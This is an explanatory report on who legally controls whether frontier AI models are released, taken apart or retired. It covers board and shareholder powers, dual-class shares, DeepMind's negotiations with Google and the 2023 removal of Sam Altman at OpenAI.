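# Founders, boards and acquirers: who decides whether an AI model is released, taken apart or retired

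## Who has the legal power to decide what happens to an AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, train these models, sell access to them and later withdraw them. Training produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and whoever holds the weights can run, copy or alter the model. The company therefore decides what happens to its model, and company law determines who makes that decision.

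The people who built a model often know its dangers best, but they do not necessarily make the final decision about it. An override is a decision by someone with greater power that sets aside the judgement of the person or body responsible for the model's safety. Overrides can come from an owner, as when Google refused the founders of its laboratory DeepMind the independence they had sought, or from investors and employees. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, by the law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025), describes how OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and how he returned within a week after investors and employees put pressure on the board. No acquirer is publicly known to have ordered a frontier model taken apart or retired over the safety objections of its developer (the company or laboratory that trained it).

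### What there is to decide

The first decision is whether to train the model. Once a company trains a more capable model, somebody could steal or misuse the weights even if no customer ever uses them. A pause in training is easy to reverse because the company can resume from a saved copy. Completing a training run is harder to undo because, even if the company deletes the weights, its staff still know how they made them.

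Most developers release a model through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on servers the developer controls. The developer can filter those requests, watch for misuse and cut customers off. The alternative is to publish the weights for anyone to download. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) compared the two and found publication riskier for highly capable models. Users can remove the safeguards, and no reliable method exists to stop them. They can also train the model further to add dangerous abilities, so the results of the developer's safety tests may no longer hold. If the developer later corrects a flaw, it cannot make anyone install the new version. The paper grants that publication has real benefits, including outside scrutiny and less concentrated control over AI, and it recommends withholding only models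 whose risks are extreme. But publication is the only kind of release that cannot be reversed, and it ends the developer's own power to decide what happens to the model. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that regulators then have no company in which to place a supervisor.

Delaying a release gives a company time for testing and repairs, but it loses revenue and perhaps market position. Restricting who may use a model, or for what, reduces exposure to its risks while letting some customers keep access. A company can lift a delay or restriction at any time, whether because the worry proved unfounded or because a new chief executive wants the sales. Many developers have a safety framework, a published policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and is meant to make such choices less discretionary. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)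 quotes passages from the framework of G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. They require G42 to restrict deployment if it cannot reach the required level of protection against misuse, and to pause further development if it cannot secure the model well enough. A governance board of four company officers, including the general counsel, oversees this. The same assessment gave G42 a score of zero on naming the person responsible for each risk.

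Dissecting a model can mean taking apart the model itself or the organisation behind it. Researchers who examine a model's internals may find a hidden flaw, and they leave the model unchanged. If the owner splits up the team, the model may stay in service after the people who understood its failures have gone. The owner can also transfer parts of the system elsewhere or train a second model to copy the first one's abilities, though the copy may lack the original's safeguards. An owner who regrets any of this may be unable to reassemble the team or recall the copied abilities.

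Retiring a model means withdrawing it from use. If the company keeps the weights, it can bring the model back or let researchers study it, but it must keep protecting the weights from theft. Deleting every copy removes that risk but also destroys evidence that researchers could have studied. Training again on the same data would ordinarily produce a similar model with different weights. Retirement and deletion don't affect copies that outsiders have already downloaded.

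### The owner, and the people who act for it

The company that trains a model normally owns the weights. Its engineers typically sign contracts that assign their work to the company, which guards the weights as a trade secret on machines it owns or rents. Whether copyright also protects a file of learned numbers is unsettled. A founder who designed the model has no personal right to take it. The founder's power has to come from voting shares, an office such as chief executive or director, a contract, or the ability to leave and take colleagues along.

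Most of the relevant American law comes from Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated. Section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* gives the board of directors responsibility for managing a corporation, unless the statute or the corporation's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the board, and the board appoints the chief executive, as the textbook chapter *Functions And Powers Of Directors* describes. Shareholders have no right to direct the company's daily operations, according to the online law textbook Open Casebook. A shareholder with 60% of the votes therefore cannot order a company to release a model, but can usually replace the directors with people who will release it.

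Under the default rules, a board can meet with a majority of its directors and decide by a majority of those present. On a board of seven, this means four directors can meet and three of them can dismiss the chief executive. The board may also hand many of its powers to a committee, even a committee of one, and a charter may give some directors more votes than others. A company could use these rules to create a safety committee with the power to stop a launch. Fan and Nguyen would go further and have the law require AI start-ups to set up a safety committee at board level.

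In practice, a chief executive makes most decisions, including when to launch a model, because boards meet seldom and delegate a great deal. But the board can take that authority back. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that the board hires and fires executives. A founder who is also chief executive can therefore hold back a model only as long as the directors allow it.

Investors in young companies usually want more than an ordinary vote. According to Fan and Nguyen, venture capital firms insist on board seats and take preferred shares, which often carry a veto over certain major corporate acts. If they control the board, they can influence who runs the company and whether it is sold. They can also end up owning most of the company, as in a lawsuit Fan and Nguyen cite over the start-up NetScaler, where the venture firm Sequoia had come to own 60% and the founder 3%. A company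 that runs short of money may have to accept new investors on terms that include a new board.

Lenders who hold no shares have no vote, but their loans may contain conditions, and some loans convert into shares. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a financing that reached the Delaware courts, in which convertible debt would raise a group of investors' stake from about 25% of a company's stock to nearly 85%.

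Cloud partners, the companies that supply computing power, get their leverage from what a developer owes and needs. Amazon and Google both own large stakes in Anthropic, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them among the holders of its non-voting shares. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). These bills presumably fall due whether or not a model ships on time, so delaying a release for safety costs more than the lost sales. SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, also supplies Anthropic with computing power under a contract worth $1.25 billion a month, according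 to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

Founders without enough votes to block a decision sometimes seek that power by contract, for example through an agreement that the company will not take certain major steps without their approval. In an opinion published by Delaware Courts, a judge held that a founder's right of this kind violated section 141 of the state's corporate statute because it was part of an agreement about how to govern the company. The judge added that a similar clause could well be valid in a commercial agreement. Delaware has since amended the statute, so the opinion is not a guide to current law. The distinction is still useful because a cloud partner's veto would more naturally be part of a commercial contract, while a founder's would look like governance. A founder's right is more durable if it is written into the charter, where section 141 expressly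 allows exceptions.

### How votes become control

Dual-class shares are the usual way for founders to keep power after selling most of the company. One class carries more votes per share than the other, and the founders hold it. Take a company with 100 shares, of which the founder holds 10. At one vote per share the founder has a tenth of the votes. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each, the founder has 100 votes and everyone else has 90, which makes 100 out of 190, or 52.6%. In general, a holder with a fraction *s* of the shares at *k* votes each has

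*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

of the votes, if all other shares carry one. With ten votes a share, anything above one eleventh of the shares (about 9.1%) is a majority. The founder in the example is only just above that line, and small changes matter.

| Change to the example | Founder's votes | All votes | Founder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every share has one vote | 10 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Founder's shares have ten votes | 100 | 190 | 52.6% |
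| Company then issues 10 new one-vote shares | 100 | 200 | 50.0% |
| Instead, founder sells one share, which drops to one vote | 90 | 181 | 49.7% |
| Founder sells all ten shares, which drop to one vote | 0 | 100 | 0% |

A founder can also hold a majority of the shareholder vote without controlling the board. On a board of five, a founder with 52.6% of the vote elects every director if all shares vote together for every seat. But if the charter lets investors choose three directors through their preferred shares, the founder picks only two. The other three can then vote to release a model over the founder's objection or dismiss the founder as chief executive. The founder's majority cannot remove those three without cause, because under section 141 only the class that elected them can do so.

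A veto works differently because it can only block an action. If the investors can veto a sale, the founder's 100 votes are not enough to approve one. That veto doesn't help an investor who wants a model released sooner, unless its wording also covers releases.

A sale of the whole company changes the result most of all. A merger generally needs approval by the board and then by the shareholders, and with 52.6% the founder can ordinarily block it at the second step. After closing, the acquirer owns every share. The ten-vote shares are gone, and the acquirer can install its own directors and, through them, its own policy on release or retirement. A founder worried about a model's treatment is thus strongest just before agreeing to sell, and anything not in the contract by then depends on the new owner's goodwill. (In a licence-and-hire deal, a larger company licenses a start-up's technology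 and hires its key staff without buying the company, which may leave all these votes in place and beside the point.)

Voting power in real dual-class companies can be more lopsided than in the example. SpaceX, a Texas corporation, has owned xAI, the developer of the Grok models, since February 2026, so SpaceX's board now has the final say over Grok. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its Class B shares carry ten votes each and the right to elect a majority of the board, and that Elon Musk will control the outcome of matters that need shareholder approval. Axios reported his voting power as 85.1% before the listing. Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman. In a letter described by Fortune (2026), the overseers of several pension funds objected that he could therefore be fired only if he voted against himself,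 while other shareholders carried most of the economic risk.

The arrangement is common. Lichtenberg, using figures compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter, reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Ritter also found that dual-class technology companies listed since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4. These shareholder returns are a reasonable argument for letting founders keep control, but they are not evidence about the safety of anyone's products. In Anthropic's version, a single founders' share always carries 50.1% of the general vote and a separate trust elects most of the board. This avoids the dilution shown in the table.

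### What directors may take into account

Directors' fiduciary duty limits how they can use their power. It legally requires them to act with care and loyalty toward the corporation and those it serves. According to the State of Delaware, care means reading the material information critically before deciding. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders rather than for themselves. Loyalty also rules out breaking the law for profit, so the board cannot skip a safeguard that a statute requires.

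Courts enforce these duties lightly. Under the business judgement rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if the directors made it with due care and in good faith and most of them had no conflicting interest in it. Directors breach the duty of care only through gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful person would do, and even then a charter may excuse them from paying damages. Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from employees and outside experts, so a reassuring report protects the board. A safety team's written warning has some legal weight, because it is hard for directors to ignore it and still claim to have been careful. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers companies that adopt AI rather than those that build it, likewise finds such decisions "pretty watertight" against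 shareholder challenge.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation are supposed to pursue the interests of stockholders, but they have wide discretion over how. That discretion protects a decision to hold a model back as much as a decision to release it quickly. Directors can lawfully withhold a model if, for example, they reasonably conclude that releasing it would lead to lawsuits and lost customers. They would be on weaker legal ground if they admitted that they were sacrificing stockholders' interests for the good of humanity.

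A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's public benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Under the PBC provisions of Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, directors satisfy the duty to balance these interests as long as their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgement would approve it. Members of the public who stand to benefit cannot sue to enforce this duty. Only stockholders can, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

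The two forms differ most clearly in a sale. When directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation sell control of it, the *Revlon* doctrine, from a 1986 case, requires them to seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. At that point, a founder's argument that a lower bidder would treat the model more carefully carries little weight. On 29 July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for the first time on a sale of control of a PBC, MPower Financing (the company with the convertible debt). According to Wachtell Lipton (2026), it held that directors approving such a sale need not maximise stockholder value. A PBC's board may therefore prefer the more careful bidder, but the ruling does not require it to, and a board that balanced the interests and took the highest offer would have the same protection. The case was also a poor test of safety arguments because, according to Simmerman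 and colleagues, the plaintiffs complained mainly about money and did not challenge the board's balancing as a whole.

A nonprofit has no stockholders with a claim on its profits. Its directors serve the purpose in its charter, and they may give up revenue for that purpose without having to argue that doing so is profitable in the long run. They still need a great deal of money to train frontier models, which is why OpenAI's nonprofit came to control a for-profit company with outside investors. Because a nonprofit has no stockholders who can sue, enforcing the directors' duties falls mostly to a state's attorney general.

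### Founders' judgement and directors' judgement

None of these rules settles whose view of a model's safety is right. A founder may have spent months with the test results and seen behaviour that the directors know only from a slide. But the founder may also own a fortune in shares, want to stay in charge, or be racing a rival, and any of these can lead them to overstate or understate the risk. Directors who step in may be protecting a quarter's revenue, or they may be the only people able to stop a founder who is moving too fast. Knowing who is a founder and who is a director does not help to tell these cases apart, and founders do not always agree among themselves. In the OpenAI dispute, according to one account that Fan and Nguyen cite, the co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman favoured commercialisation, while another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, favoured the nonprofit mission.

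Strong founder control can therefore help a cautious founder resist impatient investors, but it can also let a reckless one ignore everybody. The courts mostly avoid this problem by asking whether the decision-makers were informed and free of conflicts, which judges can examine. Whether the model was safe to release is a technical question, and the evidence usually stays inside the company. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that laboratories publish a map of who governs what and a register of their decisions, arguing that this would reveal little to competitors. Outsiders could then see who had made a decision, even if they could not judge whether it was sound.

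## What happened when DeepMind's founders sought independence from Google?

DeepMind is a London laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do intellectual work at least as well as people. They sold it to Google in January 2014 and spent most of the next seven years negotiating to regain some of the control they had sold. Google ended the talks in 2021. The two sides were arguing about who would decide what happened to future AI systems far more powerful than any yet built.

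### The sale and its ethics board

Google bought DeepMind for $600 million, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation in 1843 magazine. Accounts differ on how badly the founders needed the money. Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of the company that draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, describes tighter finances. The investor Peter Thiel, who had supplied £1.4 million of the first £2 million, declined to invest more, and Hassabis disliked fundraising. Facebook offered more than Google did, and Elon Musk also tried to buy the company, but Google had the advantage of being able to credibly promise enough computing power.

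The founders asked for protection before they signed the sale to Google, when their bargaining position was strongest. Hodson reports that the two companies agreed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drafted. It placed DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board, so Google could not take it over unilaterally. The board's membership was secret, but one of Hodson's sources said it included all three founders. DeepMind would not answer questions about the agreement.

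This was a remarkable concession from a buyer about to own every share. But the agreement was weak in practice because it covered AGI, which did not exist. Google could presumably use whatever DeepMind made in the meantime, and someone would eventually have to decide whether a system had become AGI, a question on which Google and the founders would have opposite interests. If they disagreed, the founders might have had to sue their own employer. Because the board's membership was secret, outsiders could not check whether it was doing anything.

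DeepMind's safety board seems to have done very little. It met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, with guests including Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. According to Mallaby, Hassabis hoped that the best AI researchers would work together on a single project, as physicists had on the Manhattan Project, so that nobody would have to race. Musk and Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans, and before the end of the year both were backing a new rival, OpenAI. Hassabis felt betrayed. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, later wrote in a timeline that the board had one informal meeting and that the company then effectively abandoned it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the timeline in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026).

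Four years after that meeting, Hodson still described the Ethics Board as solid legal backing for the founders. Both accounts could be true, since a contract can remain in force even if the board it provides for never meets. It is also unclear whether the guests at SpaceX belonged to the panel that the contract described.

### Nine seats and the first term sheet

In the same month as the SpaceX meeting, Google announced that it would become one of several companies under a new parent, Alphabet. This gave DeepMind's founders a possible way to leave Google while staying under Alphabet. They code-named their campaign for independence Project Mario. Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board.

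According to Mallaby, the founders proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If all nine voted, a majority would be five, so either side would need two of the independents as well as its own three members. How the independents are appointed therefore matters a lot. If Alphabet could install one ally among them, it would need only one of the other two, while DeepMind would need both.

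By 2016 the talks had produced a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal's main points. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected, arguing that Google could not let its main AI laboratory go because AI was central to its products.

The founders wanted independence because they expected AI to become enormously powerful. Pichai objected because he wanted to keep DeepMind, expecting AI to be part of everything Google sold. As DeepMind's research succeeded, both arguments grew stronger and a compromise became harder to reach.

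### What the founders could threaten

Founders can threaten to leave even when someone else owns their company. Mallaby reports that DeepMind's founders planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, and that Hoffman committed $1 billion despite his involvement in OpenAI. Hoffman's money alone would have covered nearly three years of losses at DeepMind's 2017 rate, and $5 billion would have covered nearly fourteen. Hodson gives the 2017 loss as £282 million, or roughly $360 million at that year's exchange rate.

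The founders wanted to put DeepMind into what they called a "global interest company", which would have no shareholders. English law already offers something similar in the company limited by guarantee, a form that charities often use. Its members promise to contribute a small sum if the company fails. It has no shares, so nobody could acquire it by buying a majority of them, as Google had acquired DeepMind. But it also couldn't offer its backers a stake, so they would have to donate money, lend it or pay for services.

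The Wall Street Journal reported the same aim in May 2021. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), the founders sought a legal structure used by nonprofit groups because they believed no single corporation should control such powerful AI. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which relays the Journal's story, says the options also included a partial spin-out. The Journal relied on people familiar with the talks, five years before Mallaby's book, so the broad outline doesn't depend on what Hassabis told his biographer. The sums of money come from Mallaby. He also interviewed Suleyman, who has since fallen out with Hassabis, which is some protection against a flattering version. Still, the two men were on the same side of these negotiations, and both have reasons to care how their failure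 looks.

Hodson describes other sources of strength. Many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and Google would rather pay them to work in London than see them go to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's successes also brought its owner good publicity, especially when its program AlphaGo beat a champion of the board game Go in 2016. Larry Page, the Google co-founder who ran Alphabet, was sympathetic too, and had once said that he built Google to found an AI company.

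The threat to leave was weaker than it looked, partly because the founders and early employees were waiting for an "earn-out", the date after which they could leave with their compensation from the sale. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed the founders' date back by two years. Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million. He may have cared little for money, but he would have needed other people to leave with him, and many of them had mortgages.

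The other reason was that Google owned the technology. A departing team could take its general skill and experience but would have to leave behind the code, the trained systems and the computers, then spend months or years rebuilding them. The 2014 agreement limited what Google could do with a future AGI, but that did not give the founders a right to take the work with them. Leaving would also have defeated their purpose, which was to put safeguards on DeepMind's technology, because Google would have kept the technology after the people most worried about it had left.

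### Pichai's split and the $15 billion

Pichai's own plan was to split DeepMind's research from its applied work, which turned research into products and services. Google could then keep the parts its products needed and allow the rest more independence. The split offered the founders some independence but would have broken up the organisation. It might also have put safety problems beyond the research laboratory's control, because even a laboratory with an excellent ethics board has little say over a product that another company builds from its results.

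In 2018 the two sides drew up a second term sheet, which Mallaby says provided for $15 billion over ten years. That is $1.5 billion a year, about four times DeepMind's loss in 2017, so the proposal was generous for its time. But the money would not have lasted long at the rate Anthropic now spends on computing power. To stay at the frontier, an independent DeepMind would have needed another rich backer well before the ten years were up, and would have had to renegotiate its independence.

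Meanwhile, Google showed that it could move DeepMind's applied work quickly. DeepMind Health, which Suleyman led, had agreements to provide Streams, an app meant to warn doctors when a patient's condition worsened, to four large hospital trusts in Britain's National Health Service. In November 2018 the companies announced that the division would move into Google. Hodson found that the partner hospitals got three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services, and the move appeared to break that promise. DeepMind replied that no contract would transfer without the hospital's consent, and that making Streams a Google service did not allow other Google products to use the data. Angry staff still planned to leave. The 2014 agreement did not help them because Streams was far from being AGI.

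The second term sheet collapsed too, and the founders' position weakened. At the end of 2019 Page stepped down and Pichai, the main opponent of independence, became chief executive of Alphabet as well as Google. Suleyman left DeepMind for a job at Google at about the same time. In late April 2021 Hassabis told the staff on a video call that the negotiations were over. The Journal reported that he also said an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The founders had asked for a board on which neither side had a majority.

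### Google's side of the argument

Google had bought DeepMind at the full price and then paid its bills. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff alone, while it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. The Verge, reporting the end of the talks in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), said Google had funded large losses and badly wanted to make some money from the research. The founders could have stayed independent in 2014 with less computing power, but they chose Google's resources, and it was reasonable for Google to expect something in return.

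Alphabet's directors also had duties to its stockholders. They could probably have defended making DeepMind independent as a way to keep its researchers from leaving, but they would have struggled to defend it as a gift to humanity. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin together held a majority of Alphabet's votes, so they could have replaced directors who resisted a deal, but they did not use that power.

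Later events supported Pichai's commercial judgement. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). If DeepMind had been independent by then, Google would have had to ask it for help as a supplier, and DeepMind's board would have had the power to refuse, which was the founders' purpose in seeking independence.

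There is also a safety argument for Google's side. A company without shareholders has nobody who can vote out its leaders when they make mistakes. The founders proposed to put what they considered the most dangerous technology in history under a small board that few people could remove. Google at least answers to shareholders, regulators and customers, though AI safety is not the main concern of any of them.

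Hassabis seems to have moved partly towards this view. Kirsch quotes him as saying that "safety isn't about governance structures", and that he decided to put the energy of a "trustless negotiation" into building real trust. This was reasonable, because seven years of bargaining had produced no useful board, and a trusted insider can influence many decisions that never reach a board. But such trust depends on the people involved staying in their jobs.

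### How much autonomy is left

For several years DeepMind had considerable freedom in practice. Around 2019 Hassabis reportedly turned down OpenAI's proposal for a joint venture, and he gave low priority to a project to apply AI to financial trading. He could set the research agenda even when it cost Alphabet revenue. This freedom depended on his standing within the company, and Alphabet could withdraw it at any time.

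In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) presents the merger as an attempt to keep Google from falling behind. Hassabis became head of the combined unit, which gave him authority over more people and over Google's most important models. But the laboratory lost much of its separation from the rest of Google. It now had to supply the Gemini models that Google's products ran on, so a delay in London became a problem for the whole company.

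In 2025 Pichai named Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, as Google's chief AI architect. Reuters reported that Kavukcuoglu would move from London to California and report directly to Pichai in the new job, while still reporting to Hassabis as DeepMind's technology chief.

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive, and Google did not appoint another. According to the memos from Pichai and Hassabis that Google published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Kavukcuoglu runs the unit as a senior vice president under Pichai and oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app. Hassabis is chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He will advise on models and research, but the memos do not mention a veto. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) notes that the laboratory had not traditionally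 had a chairman separate from its management. A chair can be powerful if the board can dismiss the chief executive, but Alphabet owns this unit outright and Kavukcuoglu answers to Pichai.

Hassabis said that he wanted time for the larger questions about AGI, and Pichai wrote that they had long been discussing such a role, so it would be wrong to call this a safety dispute. Google DeepMind also faced commercial pressures. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind and that several top researchers had left for competitors. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan anonymously that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, and one called the change a small step in a gradual trend. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that the unit would keep its own leadership and research autonomy, and that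 Hassabis would stay in London with much of the leadership.

The two accounts are partly about different things. Research autonomy means scientists can choose their problems. DeepMind may well keep some of it, although Engadget reports that Google recently disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, the protein-structure program for which Hassabis shared a Nobel prize. The founders had wanted authority over how Google used the technology, and nothing on the public record suggests that DeepMind has any such authority.

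Military work is the clearest example. Hassabis's critics say he sold DeepMind on the understanding that Google would keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. Google's published AI principles excluded weapons from 2018 until February 2025. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Mowshowitz regards the contract as proof that Google broke the promises it made in 2014. The contract probably did violate the spirit of the sale, but it is hard to say whether it violated the terms of the agreement, because the text is not public and, according to Hodson, the agreement dealt with AGI.

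It is also unclear whether Google overruled anybody here. Hassabis has said that DeepMind's principles have not changed. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned over the contract, replies that Hassabis co-wrote the post that removed the weapons exclusion. Hassabis may have lost an argument in private and defended the result in public. Or he may have changed his mind, in which case a board on which he kept his seat might have approved the contract too.

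### Would independent directors have been more trustworthy?

Mallaby reports doubt about whether the independent directors central to the founders' plan would have deserved more trust than Google's executives. The meeting at SpaceX is the best evidence for this doubt. Musk and Hoffman were outsiders with a declared interest in AI safety, but they soon backed a competitor, and Musk had tried to buy DeepMind the year before. A rule against directors with competing interests might have excluded him, but it would also rule out many qualified candidates, because people who understand frontier AI well enough to question a laboratory's safety tests tend to have worked for a developer, invested in one or thought about starting one.

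Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel of well-known figures from British health care and technology to oversee DeepMind's health division. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. People familiar with his departure told Hodson that he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight, and that Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, argued that its members had something better than a director's powers, because they owed no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly. A panel that can publish its findings can usefully embarrass a company, but this one did not stop Google from absorbing the division a year later. The episode also counts against assuming that the founders naturally favored oversight, because Suleyman pressed Google hard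 to accept a board with real powers but, if Hodson's sources are right, refused those powers to the panel overseeing his own work.

To be trustworthy, the directors would have needed independence, access to test results, the right to vote on a release or a contract, and protection from removal by the side they disappointed. That protection is especially difficult to provide inside a subsidiary, where the owner can normally replace the board. A company without shareholders would have solved that problem, but it would also have made a bad director almost impossible to remove.

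Even so, the case for the three independent seats is stronger than the doubt suggests. Even honest Google executives were the wrong people to judge a conflict between safety and Google's revenue, because their pay and careers depended on that revenue. Independent directors would have had faults too, but probably different ones, and neither Google nor the founders could have won a contested vote without persuading at least two of them.

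They would also have given worried employees another way to raise their concerns. Before Google signed the Pentagon contract, Turner organised a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, which more than 250 DeepMind employees signed. He also proposed a body to review such work. Finally he wrote to Hassabis, who told him to send the proposal to two senior policy staff. By Turner's account, they did not act on it before the contract was signed. Everyone he approached inside the company worked for Google. A director from outside Google could have put the proposal on a board's agenda and asked for a vote before the signing.

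## What did OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman show about a board's power?

Independent directors at OpenAI had the kind of power that DeepMind's founders failed to get from Google. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2023 it also had a for-profit arm, which sold ChatGPT and had taken money from Microsoft and other investors. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organisation, and no investor could vote a director out. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder. Altman got his job back five days later, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

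Much of the evidence about those days comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying the nonprofit mission. The jury decided in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whose account of 2023 is right. Many of the people involved also had something to gain or lose. Musk owns a rival developer, and Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who started the move against Altman, now runs his own start-up. But Sutskever still holds a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His testimony against its chief executive is somewhat more credible because he has a financial reason to protect the company.

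### How four directors came to agree

Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Altman, Sutskever (the chief scientist) and Greg Brockman (the president and chairman) worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI (2023) noted in its announcement of the dismissal that the independent directors held no equity in the company.

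Under OpenAI's bylaws, a majority of the board could remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Earlier in 2023 the board had nine members, so removing Altman would have taken five votes. Three directors then left, including Reid Hoffman, an investor who had backed DeepMind's bid for independence. With six directors, four votes were enough. Altman and Brockman were very unlikely to vote against themselves, so in practice, removing Altman needed the votes of Sutskever and all three independent directors.

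Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony of 1 October 2025, shows that he was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". His alliance with the independent directors was fragile. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. Sutskever thought that publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her leaving the board with Altman and at one point supported it. If an ally of Altman's had taken her seat, Altman's opponents would have had only three of the six votes.

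The independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots to support his complaints, and the request probably came from D'Angelo. Sutskever began his 52-page memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. He sent it only to the three independent directors because he feared Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he heard of them. He used a disappearing email because he worried the memo might leak. He also sent the board a memo criticising Brockman.

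The main memo relied heavily on Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who supplied most or all of the screenshots. She also told Sutskever that Y Combinator, a start-up investor Altman had once run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from another executive, and Sutskever included the claim without asking that executive about it. The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, but Sutskever recalled no discussion of interviewing them. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to them himself, he said it had not occurred to him.

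One passage of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a colleague thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Sutskever testified that in hindsight he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed the review, and still did not know whether the model had gone through it. He did not withdraw the memo's conclusions, but said he had learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

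### From the dismissal to the staff letter

The directors told Altman of their decision on a video call at about noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, and announced it half an hour later. The announcement said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which had made it harder for the board to do its job, but it gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay on as an employee, and he quit within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people left the same day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

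At a meeting after the dismissal, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever's deposition, Toner replied that letting this happen would be consistent with the mission. Her position is coherent for a nonprofit, because closing a company that is making the world less safe could serve the mission, though many people have treated her remark as absurd. Sutskever agreed that Toner's claim could be true in extreme circumstances but did not think OpenAI was in them. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner later said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic.

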